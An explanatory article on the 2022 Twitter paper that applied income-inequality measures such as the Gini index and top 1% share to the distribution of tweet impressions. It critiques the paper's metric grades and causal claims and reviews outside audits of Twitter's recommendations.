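# Measuring unequal exposure on Twitter: the 2022 paper on distributional inequality metrics

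## Why Twitter's researchers turned to measures of income inequality

In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (2022), Tomo Lazovich, Luca Belli and colleagues used economists' measures of income inequality to study how unevenly attention is distributed among authors on Twitter (now X). They compared seven measures using data from more than 100 million authors who posted in August 2021. About 1% of authors received about 80% of all impressions. An impression is logged when at least half of a tweet is visible on screen for at least 500 milliseconds. The distribution was most uneven for tweets that Twitter recommended from accounts the reader did not follow. The researchers gave their highest rating to one of the simplest measures, the share of the total that goes to the top 1% (or any other top slice) of the population.

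The preprint appeared on 3 February 2022, and the journal *Patterns* published the final version on 12 August 2022. Seven of the eight authors worked at Twitter. The other, Ferenc Huszár of the University of Cambridge, took part as a consultant to the company. Lazovich was a senior researcher on Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team, which was unrelated to Facebook's parent company. Rumman Chowdhury, the last author listed, directed the team.

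Twitter presented META in April 2021 as a group of engineers, researchers and data scientists who would look for unintended harms in the company's algorithms and help decide which to tackle first. Rappler reported that the first analyses it promised included a fairness assessment of home timeline recommendations. Chowdhury had led responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture and then founded the startup Parity AI before joining Twitter. In an interview for Tech Brew's *A "building the plane as you fly it" moment* (2021), she said she would be disappointed in a job that consisted only of publishing papers, because people inside a company have a responsibility to change its products. The 2022 paper fits that ambition, since much of it concerns whether an engineer could routinely compute a given metric and explain it to colleagues. Twitter laid the team off in November 2022, Gizmodo (2022) reported.

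### How Twitter assembled the home timeline

The home timeline is the feed most users see first when they open Twitter. Until 2016 it showed tweets and retweets from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Twitter then introduced machine learning to choose and order them, but kept 1% of accounts on the old feed as a control group. Researchers use this kind of feed as a chronological baseline for the ranked one.

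*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) described how Twitter's ranked timeline worked. Software selected and filtered tweets, then ordered them partly by models' predictions of whether the reader would like, retweet or reply to each one. The models used features of the tweet, such as its inferred topic, as well as the reader's habits, engagement with the author's earlier tweets, and past contact between the reader and the author.

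No platform can run such models on every post for every reader. As Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich explain in *The Myth of The Algorithm* (2023), a model that needs less computation, or a set of rules, first picks a shortlist of candidates, and the more computationally intensive model ranks only those. A tweet left off the shortlist has no chance of a high rank. About 1,500 candidates per reader entered the ranking stage when Twitter published details in 2023, according to *Context-Based Tweet Engagement Prediction* (2023), but the number may have been different in 2021.

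Candidates came from several sources. In-network tweets came from authors the reader followed. Out-of-network tweets came from everyone else, and in the February preprint Lazovich and colleagues sorted these by the route that brought them in:

- tweets that someone the reader followed had liked;
- tweets that algorithms picked from patterns in the social graph, the web of who follows whom;
- a mixed remainder, which included suggestions based on recent searches and replies to in-network tweets.

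Topic suggestions fell in between, because a reader can follow a topic without following the people who tweet about it.

The 2022 paper found that out-of-network recommendations spread attention less widely among authors than in-network ranking does, even though they can bring a tweet to strangers and in-network ranking can only bring it to people who already follow its author. The models' target may help explain this, since they were built around the reader's response. *Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline* (2020), the paper for Twitter's machine-learning contest, likewise defined the ranking task as predicting engagement, on the grounds that people come back more often when they see the most relevant tweets first. That objective does not account for how views are divided among authors.

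### Group fairness metrics and their practical limits

Researchers who look for bias in algorithms mostly use group fairness metrics, which compare a system's performance or outcomes between demographic groups. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) decides which of ten people from three groups get a desirable outcome such as a loan.

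| Group | Applicants | Deserve a loan | Get a loan | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 75% |

The classifier is fair when judged by acceptance rate, because half of each group gets a loan, but unfair when judged by accuracy, because in group 2 it turns down the only deserving applicant and accepts two of the three undeserving ones. Researchers in the field have long disagreed about which metric should count. Twitter's researchers had a more basic problem, because they could hardly compute any of these metrics.

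The most immediate obstacle was a lack of data. Comparing groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and a hundred million ordinary authors come with no such labels. Companies often choose not to collect this information, for privacy or legal reasons, and what they do have is noisy. They could infer it, but Lazovich and colleagues point out that inference brings its own risks and biases. Groups can still be compared where membership is public, as Huszár and colleagues did by party for 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries. For news outlets, they had to rely on two competing ratings of political slant, and their results differed depending on which rating they used.

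Most group metrics also assume that the model is a classifier. If a model approves or refuses loans, for example, one can count its wrong approvals and wrong refusals. A feed ranks posts, and it is not obvious what would make the fourth one a "false positive". This objection does not apply to the fairness measures for rankings that other researchers had developed by 2022, some of which treat exposure itself as the thing to allocate fairly. The preprint cites several of these measures but criticizes them for still examining one model at a time.

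The third difficulty is that what happens to an author on Twitter depends on many connected models. Lum and Lazovich give the example of the model that suggests whom to follow. If it favours certain accounts, those accounts gain followers, and their tweets then enter more timelines as in-network candidates. A ranking model with no bias of its own would still pass that advantage along. Models that are each fair in isolation can also produce unfair results together, so auditing them separately may miss the problem.

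This last reason would hold even if Twitter had perfect demographic data. It does not rule out group metrics, though, because with such data the team could have compared the impressions each group received. The case for inequality measures therefore depends on both the interacting models, which are a reason to measure final outcomes, and the missing demographic data, which are a reason to measure those outcomes without groups.

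### Treating impressions like income

A distributional inequality metric measures how unevenly a quantity is spread over a whole population, without reference to groups. To compute one for Twitter, an analyst adds up the impressions each author received in a month, ranks the authors by total, and calculates, for example, the top 1%'s share. This requires no demographic data and covers every impression, regardless of which model delivered it.

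Lazovich and colleagues compare exposure to income because the two share a few properties. An author's impressions cannot fall below zero. The total supply is limited because readers have only so much attention. Exposure can also bring material benefits, since people use Twitter to organise social movements, show their work while looking for a job, and build an audience. The link to money is more direct on other platforms, such as for sellers on Amazon or musicians on Spotify. In a plain-language summary from June 2022, Lazovich described the "rich" on Twitter as users who received many impressions in the past, so they now have many followers and are likely to receive more. Lazovich also mentioned there that most Twitter users felt few people or nobody saw their tweets.

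The comparison with income is imperfect. More money is nearly always good for the person who gets it, but a tweet can gain impressions because it is widely ridiculed as well as because it helps someone get a job. The preprint acknowledges that the metrics suit quantities for which less skew is an improvement, and that they are less useful where benefit and harm are hard to tell apart. For misinformation or extremist material, a more even distribution of impressions would not be an improvement. Lum and Lazovich argue that any exposure to overtly harmful content is undesirable and suggest simply tracking how many people see it.

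Equal exposure is a doubtful target even for harmless tweets. Someone who posts once a month has no evident claim to the audience of someone who posts every day. Moving impressions from one author to another, unlike moving money through a tax, also changes what a third person reads, and that reader may have preferred the original tweet. Lum and Lazovich discuss a rival ideal, under which exposure should be proportional to the size of the audience that would welcome the content. That audience is hard to measure because the obvious proxy is follower counts, which past recommendations helped to produce. They suggest tracking inequality together with a measure of reader satisfaction, so that nobody reduces inequality by filling feeds with tweets people don't want.

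Political philosophy has no ready answer to how unequal attention should be either. In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the usual ideas about freedom of expression are badly suited to the question, and that the principles for distributing attention online still have to be worked out. Twitter can therefore use an inequality metric to measure how concentrated attention is and whether it is becoming more so, but not to decide how concentrated it should be.

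### Forerunners

Researchers had observed before 2022 that a few Twitter users hold most of the attention. Zhu and Lerman (2016), in *Attention Inequality in Social Media*, followed about 5,600 randomly selected users, and the accounts those users followed, from March to October 2014. The top 20% of users had more than 96% of all followers and received 93% of retweets. The Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and values near 1 are extreme concentration, was 0.94 for followers, compared with roughly 0.8 for wealth in the United States. Differences in how much people tweeted did not account for this, since the index for tweets posted was only 0.59. Frequently retweeted users tended to gain followers, while users with few followers were more likely to lose some. Zhu and Lerman also saw a benefit in inequality, since people who have all seen the same video have something in common to talk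 about.

Outside researchers had no access to impressions, so they used followers, retweets and mentions as stand-ins. In 2014 the home timeline was still chronological, so its ranking algorithm cannot have produced the concentration they recorded.

Speicher and colleagues, who devised the loan example, linked inequality statistics to algorithmic fairness. To compare how unfair two algorithms are, they gave each person a benefit score and measured how unequal the scores were. In their main version, someone who gets an undeserved loan scores 2, anyone who gets the correct decision scores 1, and a deserving applicant who is refused scores 0. The classifier in the table then has an unfairness of 0.2, and a second one that makes more mistakes has 0.3. The index they chose is the exact sum of inequality between groups and inequality within them. They used this to show that tuning an algorithm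 only to reduce inequality between groups can increase inequality within them by enough to raise the total.

Some fairness measures score individuals by comparing what they received with what they deserved. Twitter had no record of how much attention each tweet deserved, so Lazovich and colleagues counted raw impressions. As a result, a high score on their metrics does not show whether the attention was earned.

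The closest model was work at LinkedIn. In *Fairness through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) added an inequality measure to the company's A/B tests, in which a random set of users gets a new feature and the rest do not. Such tests normally compare averages. If ten users each visit a site once a day and a new feature doubles total visits, the average is the same whether all ten now visit twice a day or a few visit constantly and the others have stopped visiting. LinkedIn's team therefore also compared the two sets of users on the Atkinson index, an inequality measure with a parameter that sets how much weight the low end of the distribution gets.

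They had a further reason for looking beyond protected groups such as women or ethnic minorities. On a social network, a feature can widen the gap between well-connected and poorly connected people, and no law lists "has few contacts" as a protected category. Every month the team picked out the experiments with the largest effects on inequality, in either direction, and met the people who ran them. Often the effect was unintended. One feature that did well was Instant Job Notifications, which alerted suitable job seekers within minutes of a new posting. It raised engagement more among poorly connected members, who were less likely to hear of the job through acquaintances. (LinkedIn scrambled the published percentages for confidentiality, so only the direction of the result is informative.)

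Lazovich and colleagues describe their work as an attempt to generalise this approach to a broader set of social media uses. They tested a family of metrics, where LinkedIn had used one, and broke the results down by the source of each recommendation. LinkedIn had run an experiment that assigned a feature to users at random, so it could attribute a change in inequality to that feature. Lazovich and colleagues instead analysed logs of what Twitter showed to everyone, and left the use of their metrics in A/B tests to future work.

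## The seven metrics and how the paper graded them

Most of the seven metrics are easiest to understand on a Lorenz curve, a graph of how a total is divided among a population. For Twitter, an analyst ranks authors from fewest impressions to most, then plots the share of all impressions held by the bottom 10%, the bottom 20%, and so on up to 100%. If every author had the same number of impressions, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The more unequal the distribution, the further the curve falls below that diagonal.

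Take ten authors with 200 impressions between them:

| Author | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| Share held by this author and all before | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3.5% | 6% | 10% | 20% | 100% |

The curve lies flat for the first two authors, barely rises until the ninth, and then jumps from 20% to 100%.

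### The Gini and Atkinson indices

The Gini index is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. Comparing authors in pairs gives the same number:

G = (sum of |Vᵢ − Vⱼ| over all pairs) / (2K²μ)

Here V is an author's impressions, K is the number of authors and μ is their mean. The sum counts each pair in both directions and includes each author's zero difference from themselves. In the example the average difference is 32.56 and twice the mean is 40, so the index is 0.814. (The verbal definition in the preprint leaves out the doubling of the mean, but its formula has it.)

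Authors with no impressions have a large effect on this figure. Without the first two authors, the Gini index of the other eight is about 0.77. In general, if a share z of the population has nothing, then

G = z + (1 − z) × (Gini of the rest)

which in this case is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7675 = 0.814. The index therefore depends on whom the analyst counts. Lazovich and colleagues kept authors with no impressions if Twitter had selected at least one of their tweets for a timeline, and left out authors with no followers. A different rule would have changed the Gini index without any change in what Twitter showed to readers.

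The Atkinson index adds a parameter, ε, called the aversion to inequality:

A = 1 − (1/μ) × [(1/K) × sum of Vᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

With ε = 0.5, the Atkinson index uses the square root of each author's impressions. The roots average 2.733, and squaring that gives 7.47. Dividing by the mean of 20 gives 0.37, and subtracting this from 1 gives an index of about 0.63. Economists call 7.47 the equally distributed equivalent because someone with this degree of aversion to inequality would consider 7.47 impressions for every author as good as the actual distribution. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) points out that the Gini index also has an equally distributed equivalent, but one that weights people by their rank. Both indices therefore contain a value judgement, which can be adjusted in the Atkinson index by changing ε.

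Raising ε gives more weight to the low end, but zeros limit the choice of ε, because if any author has no impressions, the index is 1 whenever ε is 1 or more. At ε = 1, the formula uses the geometric mean, which multiplies all the values together, so a single zero makes it zero. Above 1, the exponent 1 − ε is negative, so an author's term in the sum grows without limit as their impressions approach zero. The outer exponent is also negative, so the bracket raised to that exponent approaches zero and the index approaches 1. In the example, the eight authors with impressions have an index of 0.78 at ε = 1. Including the two with none raises it to 1, and it would be 1 even if the other eight had equal impressions.

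Lazovich and colleagues used ε = 0.5 because it separated the types of engagement well and was numerically stable. At that setting, zeros affect the Atkinson index exactly as they affect Gini. The Atkinson index is 0.53 for the eight authors and 0.63 for all ten.

### Five simpler measures

The other five metrics compare slices of the population:

- **Percentile ratio.** This divides the value at one percentile by the value at another, usually the 80th by the 20th or the 90th by the 10th. Both are undefined in the example, because the author at the bottom percentile has zero. The 80th divided by the 50th is 8/2 = 4, and would still be 4 if the top author had 16,000 impressions.
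- **Share ratio.** This divides the total held by a top slice by the total held by a bottom slice. The top 20% hold 180 impressions and the bottom 20% hold none, so the 80/20 share ratio is undefined too.
- **Top X% share.** The top 10% of authors (one person) hold 80% of impressions.
- **Equivalent to top X%.** This is the percentage of authors, counted from the bottom, who together hold as much as the top X%. For the top 10% it is 97.5%.
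- **Percentage of equal share.** This is the point at which the bottom and the top each hold half. It is 93.75%, so the top 6.25% have as much as everyone else.

The last two figures split the top author into fractions because there are only ten people. With "equivalent to top X%", the two groups being compared can also overlap, as the bottom 97.5% and the top 10% do here, and a larger population would not remove this oddity. Whenever the top group holds more than half of the total, the matching bottom group must include some of the same people. On Twitter, the top 1% alone hold far more than half.

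### The criteria and the grades

Lazovich and colleagues graded the metrics on eight criteria, with an engineer's everyday needs in mind:

- **Population invariance:** the metric means the same thing for populations of different sizes.
- **Adjustability:** the user can focus it on different parts of the distribution.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying everyone's value by the same number leaves it unchanged.
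- **Subgroup decomposability:** it is easy to calculate from the metric's values for subgroups.
- **User focus:** it relates directly to people's experience, in units that describe the population.
- **Interpretability:** non-experts can understand a change in it.
- **Stability:** it gives similar values when the analyst resamples from similar distributions.
- **Effect size:** it differs clearly between distributions that differ in skew.

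| Metric | Population | Adjustable | Scale | Subgroups | User focus | Interpretability | Stability | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Low | High | Medium |
| Atkinson | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Low | High | Medium |
| Top X% share | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | High | High | High |
| Percentile ratio | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Medium | Low | Medium |
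| Share ratio | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Equivalent to top X% | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Medium | High | Low |
| % of equal share | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | High | High | Low |

The top X% share failed only the subgroup criterion. It did well on the qualitative criteria because people already talk about income in terms of top shares, and well on effect size because it varied more than the other metrics between types of engagement and between sources of recommendations. Gini had less room to vary, since it was above 0.95 for every type of engagement.

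Economists usually require an inequality measure to fall when some of the total moves from a richer person to a poorer one, but the list omits this property. Komarova (2026), in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, considers only indices that have a strict form of it. The top X% share does not have that strict form. Suppose the ninth author in the example loses ten impressions and the two authors with none gain five each. Gini falls from 0.814 to 0.765 and Atkinson from 0.63 to 0.54, but the top 10% share stays at 80%. A team that tracked only the top share would miss that two authors had gained an audience.

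The top share also depends on which authors the analyst counts. Adding ten authors with no impressions would raise it from 80% to 90%, because the top 10% would then be two people instead of one.

Some of the other grades are hard to defend. The two equivalence metrics failed population invariance because, according to the preprint, the percentage they produce corresponds to a different number of users when the population changes. But the top share passed, even though the top 1% is a million people on a platform of 100 million and ten million on a platform of a billion. The usual test is to duplicate everyone, and all seven metrics pass it. With two copies of each of the ten authors, for example, the Lorenz curve is the same and the percentage of equal share is still 93.75%. *Norm-based measures of inequality* follows the convention that populations with the same Lorenz curve have the same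 distribution.

The equivalence metrics got a low grade for effect size because their values cluster near 100%. When the group holding half of all impressions shrinks to a tenth of its former size, the metric can rise by as little as from 99% to 99.9%. The difference is obvious when these values are expressed as "the top 1%" and "the top 0.1%".

The researchers could calculate the 80/20 ratios only for impressions, because the bottom 20% of authors received no likes, retweets or other engagement. The ratios' "medium" grade for effect size therefore cannot reflect a comparison between types of engagement. Their low grade for stability is fair as a practical warning, but the stated reason is that the ratios can become huge or undefined, whereas the researchers based the other metrics' high grades on bootstrap resampling (drawing new samples from the same authors and recalculating). That test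 is easy to pass with more than 100 million authors, and it measures sampling error, not whether a metric holds steady from one month to the next.

### What decomposability requires

A company might want to know how much of the inequality among its authors lies between groups, such as countries or new and old accounts, and how much lies within them. Lazovich and colleagues marked only Gini and Atkinson as suitable for this. According to a footnote in the February preprint, the total Atkinson index is the sum of the subgroup indices, and the total Gini is the population-weighted average of the subgroup Ginis.

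Neither of the footnote's rules is correct, because they leave out the inequality between groups. If two authors in one group have 1 impression each and two in another have 3 each, both groups score 0 on both indices, since everyone within a group is equal. Any sum or average of those scores is also 0. But for all four authors together, the Gini index is 0.25 and the Atkinson index with ε = 0.5 is about 0.07.

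Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, gave the standard definition, which includes it:

total inequality = weighted sum of inequality within groups + inequality between group means

To find the last term, the analyst gives every person their group's mean and recalculates the index. Shorrocks showed that, among measures that do not depend on the mean, only one family of indices fits this equation. It includes the square of the coefficient of variation and two indices proposed by the economist Henri Theil, the Theil index and the mean log deviation. The Theil index weights each group by its share of the total, while the mean log deviation uses its share of the population.

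The Theil index of the ten authors is 1.511. If they are split into the five with the fewest impressions and the five with the most, inequality between the groups accounts for 0.595 and inequality within them for 0.916, with nothing left over. An author with no impressions adds zero to the Theil index but makes the mean log deviation infinite. The Theil index would therefore have worked on Twitter's data and fully met this criterion, but it was not among the seven metrics.

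The Atkinson index deserves a qualified pass. Its total equals the between-group part plus the within-group part, minus the product of the two (Harper, Ruder and colleagues, 2013, *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses*). It also meets a looser condition, that an analyst can calculate the total from each group's size, mean and index value (Shorrocks, 1984, *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*).

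Gini fails even the looser condition. Three authors with 2, 2 and 5 impressions have a mean of 3 and a Gini index of 0.22, and so do three authors with 1, 4 and 4. Add one author with 4 impressions to each trio, and the overall Gini is 0.21 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. The results differ because the added author ranks differently in each trio, which the mean and Gini index don't capture. According to the World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, when groups' income ranges overlap, a change can push a subgroup's Gini and the overall Gini in opposite directions. The preprint gave overlapping ranks as the reason for failing the other five metrics, so it should have failed Gini too.

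Economists have known about this problem since the 1970s. Komarova recounts that Graham Pyatt split the Gini index in 1976 into a within-group part, a between-group part and a residual that appears when the groups overlap, and that later writers struggled to interpret the residual. Heikkuri and Schief (2026), in *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, derive within-group and between-group terms that add up exactly to the total. Their decomposition is the only one that satisfies their axioms. It still includes a between-group term, so it does not make the footnote correct.

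Correcting these grades would not change which metric scores highest. Gini would lose a point, and the equivalence metrics would gain one but still score below the top X% share.

### Do people understand top shares better?

The researchers graded interpretability by their own judgement. They rated Gini and Atkinson low because a difference of, say, 0.05 does not translate into a number of people or an amount to redistribute. The equally distributed equivalent can be translated in that way, but few engineers would recognise it.

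An experiment from July 2026 shows how the choice of metric affects readers. In *The Metric is the Message?*, Siniakova, Sund and van der Weele (2026) showed 1,246 Americans graphs of the income distributions of six countries, two of them fictitious. One group saw only the graphs. The other four each saw one metric as well: the Gini index, the top 10% share, the bottom 40% share, or the Palma ratio, which is the top 10% share divided by the bottom 40% share. Participants rated each country's inequality and fairness from 0 to 10. They also set a tax rate to redistribute earnings among online workers, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen decision with real money.

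| Compared with seeing no metric | Perceived inequality | Perceived fairness | Chosen tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | −0.45 | +0.36 | −0.6 points (not significant) |
| Top 10% share | +0.26 | −0.30 | +4.1 points (significant only at the 10% level) |

After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Siniakova and colleagues found that people shown the top 10% share chose tax rates 3.5 percentage points higher than people shown the Gini index. They estimated that the country's actual Gini index would have to rise by 0.12 to 0.17 to have the same effect.

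The researchers also surveyed 255 academics and policy specialists, whose training is closer to that of Twitter's analysts. Those who saw Gini rated the same distributions about half a point less unequal than those who saw the top 10% share, but the two groups did not differ significantly on fairness or taxes. The experts expected the choice of metric to affect the public's preferred tax rates about three times as much as it did.

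These results concern people's reactions to the metrics more than their understanding of them. Nearly everyone could say whether a higher value of their metric meant more inequality or less, but almost a third moved it in the wrong direction when asked to estimate it after a 50% tax shared out equally. That figure combines all four metrics, so the experiment does not show that people understand top shares better than Gini. The two metrics did shift readers' judgements in opposite directions, even when readers could see the full distribution. An engineer who reports the top 1% share may find that colleagues take the problem more seriously than if they had seen a Gini index, though the experiment did not test judgements about impressions on a social network.

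## What the Twitter data showed, and whether the algorithm was the cause

For each of the more than 100 million authors in the August 2021 dataset, Lazovich and colleagues added up six kinds of engagement with that month's tweets: impressions, clicks on the author's profile, likes, retweets, replies and quote tweets (retweets with an added comment). They counted authors who received none of a particular kind as zeros.

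Counting impressions up to October barely changed the results, because the average tweet gets most of its views within a few days. With so many authors, the bootstrap errors were too small to see on almost every chart. The rule for including authors probably matters more. It left out anyone whose tweets Twitter never selected for a timeline, and including them would have made impressions look even more unevenly distributed.

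### Skew by type of engagement

The top 1% of authors received more than 70% of every kind of engagement. Their share was almost 90% for quote tweets, compared with almost 80% for impressions, according to Lazovich's June 2022 summary. If the top 1% receive 80% of impressions, each of them gets on average about 400 times as many as an author in the other 99%.

The summary also suggests that skew roughly increases with the effort an engagement takes, from glancing at a tweet to writing a comment on it. The preprint's results fit this only loosely. Profile clicks were the least skewed of the six engagement types, although a click takes more effort than a glance. Retweets and quote tweets, which pass a tweet on to the reader's own followers, were the most skewed, although a retweet takes less effort than a reply.

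Profile clicks had a lower Gini index than impressions, even though more authors had zero clicks than zero impressions and zeros push the index up. Among authors who got any, clicks must therefore have been spread more evenly than impressions. One possible reason is that readers open the profiles of people they don't recognise and have little need to look up a celebrity, but the researchers did not test this.

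### Skew by source of recommendation

For impressions only, the researchers then split each author's total among five sources: in-network tweets, topics, and three out-of-network routes (likes, the social graph and a miscellaneous group). The social graph category included SimClusters, a Twitter algorithm that sorts users into communities. Most authors received no impressions from some of these sources, so only the Gini index, the Atkinson index and the top shares gave usable results.

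In-network impressions were the least skewed, and impressions in the miscellaneous group were the most skewed. The top 1% of authors received about 77% of in-network impressions and close to 99% of impressions from some out-of-network sources.

The top 1% received about 77% of in-network impressions that month and almost 80% of all impressions, so including the other sources raised the top share by only about three percentage points. Out-of-network recommendations were more uneven, but most of the concentration was already present in tweets from accounts that readers had chosen to follow.

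### The follower explanation

Lazovich and colleagues attribute the difference between sources to the structure of the network. An in-network tweet can reach only the author's followers, so its impressions should grow roughly in proportion to their number. An out-of-network tweet can also reach the followers of those followers, for example when one of the author's followers likes it. Because each new follower can bring the tweet to several more people, the researchers expected out-of-network impressions to grow faster than the number of followers.

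Second-hand reach would grow faster than follower numbers only under some additional condition, such as a rule that several accounts the reader follows must like a tweet before Twitter recommends it. Without such a condition, if every follower has 50 followers of their own, an author with 10 followers has up to 500 second-hand readers, and an author with 1,000 followers has up to 50,000. The larger account has 100 times as many of both, and multiplying everyone's reach by the same number leaves the Gini index unchanged. Overlap between the followers' audiences would make second-hand reach grow more slowly than follower numbers.

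The researchers found that the sources with more skewed impressions delivered them to authors with more followers on average, but that comparison has only five data points. They also grouped authors by number of followers and compared in-network tweets with the miscellaneous out-of-network group. Among authors with few followers, the Gini index was much higher for out-of-network impressions. Among those with the most followers, the two indices were almost identical. In the preprint, the researchers interpret this to mean that out-of-network recommendations give only a small fraction of little-followed authors a chance to be seen.

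However, average impressions rose with follower numbers at a similar rate for both sources. If new followers expanded out-of-network reach faster than in-network reach, the out-of-network average should have risen more steeply. The test also left out tweets liked by someone the reader followed, which is the source that best fits the explanation. Follower numbers also can't explain much of the inequality inside a bin, where authors have similar numbers of followers.

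A simpler explanation for the same pattern could be that there are few impressions relative to the number of authors. Most authors then get none, and the Gini index is high even if the system treats everyone alike. The table shows what would happen if every author had the same chance of receiving each impression.

| Average impressions per author | Authors with none | Gini index | Top 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
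| 0.01 | 99% | 0.99 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.91 | 15% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.52 | 4% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 0.18 | 2% |

Kim, Adolph and colleagues documented this problem in academic publishing in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations* (2020). They simulated citations using the real numbers of articles and citations for each year from 1996 to 2014. They kept the underlying inequality constant, with an article in the top 1% always 64 times as likely to attract a citation as one in the bottom 70%. The Gini index still fell as the numbers of articles and citations grew. When they corrected the real data for volume, most of the apparent decline in citation inequality disappeared.

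On Twitter, low volume would widen the gap in inequality between in-network and out-of-network impressions for small accounts, which receive few out-of-network impressions, and close it for large accounts, which receive plenty of both. The follower bins show this pattern. But low volume cannot explain a top 1% share of 99%. If every author had an equal chance of receiving each impression, the share would be that high only if authors averaged about 0.01 impressions each. That is roughly a million impressions a month across the platform, which is implausibly few for a network of Twitter's size. To separate the two effects, an analyst could discard in-network impressions at random until both sources had the same average, and then compare the Gini indices again.

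### The missing chronological comparison

The preprint compares one part of Twitter's recommendation system with another. Twitter ranked in-network tweets too, so they do not show how exposure would have been distributed without ranking. The study identifies where exposure was most skewed, but does not establish that the algorithm caused the skew. The researchers acknowledge that they had not separated the algorithm's influence from the network's, and leave this to future work.

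Twitter could have tried to test whether its algorithm caused the inequality. Huszár and Belli, who also worked on the inequality paper, had already studied political amplification using the 1% of accounts that Twitter kept on a chronological feed. Those accounts would produce only roughly a hundredth of the impressions, and low volume raises the Gini index, but comparing them with an equally small sample of readers with ranked feeds would have dealt with that.

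Lum and Lazovich, who co-wrote the paper, later argued that even this comparison would be misleading. Their 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute examines the usual measure of amplification, which divides the impressions an account gets under the current algorithm by those it would get in a chronological feed. A chronological feed depends on whom people follow, so it preserves any advantage that past recommendations gave to certain accounts.

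Lum and Lazovich illustrate this with a simulation of 100 accounts. In every round, each account posts a number drawn at random from the same bell curve, and a post is more relevant to another account the closer their two numbers are. The algorithm shows each account the most relevant posts, but it also boosts a few arbitrarily chosen accounts. Each account then has a 5% chance of following each author it was shown. After 50 rounds, they measured amplification over the next five.

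When the boost stayed the same throughout, the measure showed no amplification, however large the boost was, because the favoured accounts had gained so many extra followers that they appeared just as often in the chronological feed. If the algorithm had been fair for the first 50 rounds, the same measure would have shown the largest boosts giving these accounts about four times as many impressions. In another version, a strong boost was followed by a weak one, and the measure fell below 1, so the algorithm seemed to be harming accounts that still had an unfair advantage.

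The simulation is deliberately simple. Its accounts follow others at random, whereas real users choose accounts that interest them. It does show convincingly that a chronological comparison can miss the effects of past recommendations. But such a comparison can still answer the narrower question of what would happen if Twitter replaced its current ranking. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, agree that no baseline is neutral and recommend comparing several algorithms with one another. In Lum and Lazovich's simulation, the chronological comparison also understates the favoured accounts' advantage, so if the ranked feed had been more unequal than the chronological one, that would still have been evidence against the ranking.

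Lum and Lazovich suggest using A/B tests to track inequality alongside reader satisfaction, which doesn't require a neutral baseline. The tests could show Twitter whether a new model spreads attention less evenly than the old one. They would be worse at detecting slow changes in who follows whom because, as Stray and colleagues point out, people in the test group still interact with everyone else. They also wouldn't show how much of the existing inequality came from years of recommendations and how much would have arisen from readers' own choices.

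### Evidence from outside the company

Outside researchers could not count every author's impressions, so they studied what appeared in individual feeds. *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter* (Bartley, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2021) used artificial accounts and found that the ranked timeline made exposure to tweets from followed accounts more unequal.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) reported a similar result from 463 volunteers, whose browsers recorded the tweets on their screens in March and early April 2023. The average Gini index was 0.72 for tweets published by the accounts a volunteer followed and 0.83 for the ones that appeared on the volunteer's screen. The 10% of followed accounts that appeared most often supplied more than 70% of those on-screen tweets.

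This extra inequality did not favour the biggest accounts. Tweets from accounts with fewer than 576 followers had a 97.5% larger share of the timeline than of the tweets available to show, while the share for accounts with more than 110,000 followers was 9.8% smaller. The algorithm also favoured accounts that tweeted rarely and accounts in the reader's community. In 85.5% of cases, out-of-network authors tended to have fewer followers than the accounts the volunteer followed. This is evidence against the idea that out-of-network recommendations mainly benefit large accounts, although Twitter may have changed its system since 2021.

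Some of the rise from 0.72 to 0.83 probably occurs because a timeline shows only some of the available tweets, so even a random selection would leave many authors with none. Inequality within one person's feed can also differ completely from inequality across the platform. If every reader saw tweets from only one author, and no two readers saw the same author, each feed would be extremely unequal even though every author had exactly one reader. The volunteers were also self-selected desktop users, and the analysis covered only accounts that at least two of them followed.

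Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) point out in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* that a chronological feed cannot serve as a baseline for out-of-network tweets, because it contains no tweets from accounts the user doesn't follow. They set up 120 artificial accounts on X and collected 9.79 million tweets between 2 October and 19 November 2024, around the US presidential election. The accounts were split into four groups of 30, which followed left-leaning media and politicians, right-leaning ones, a balanced mix, or nobody. The average Gini index for out-of-network authors was above 0.45. It was highest for the right-leaning accounts, while the accounts that followed nobody received the most diverse recommendations.

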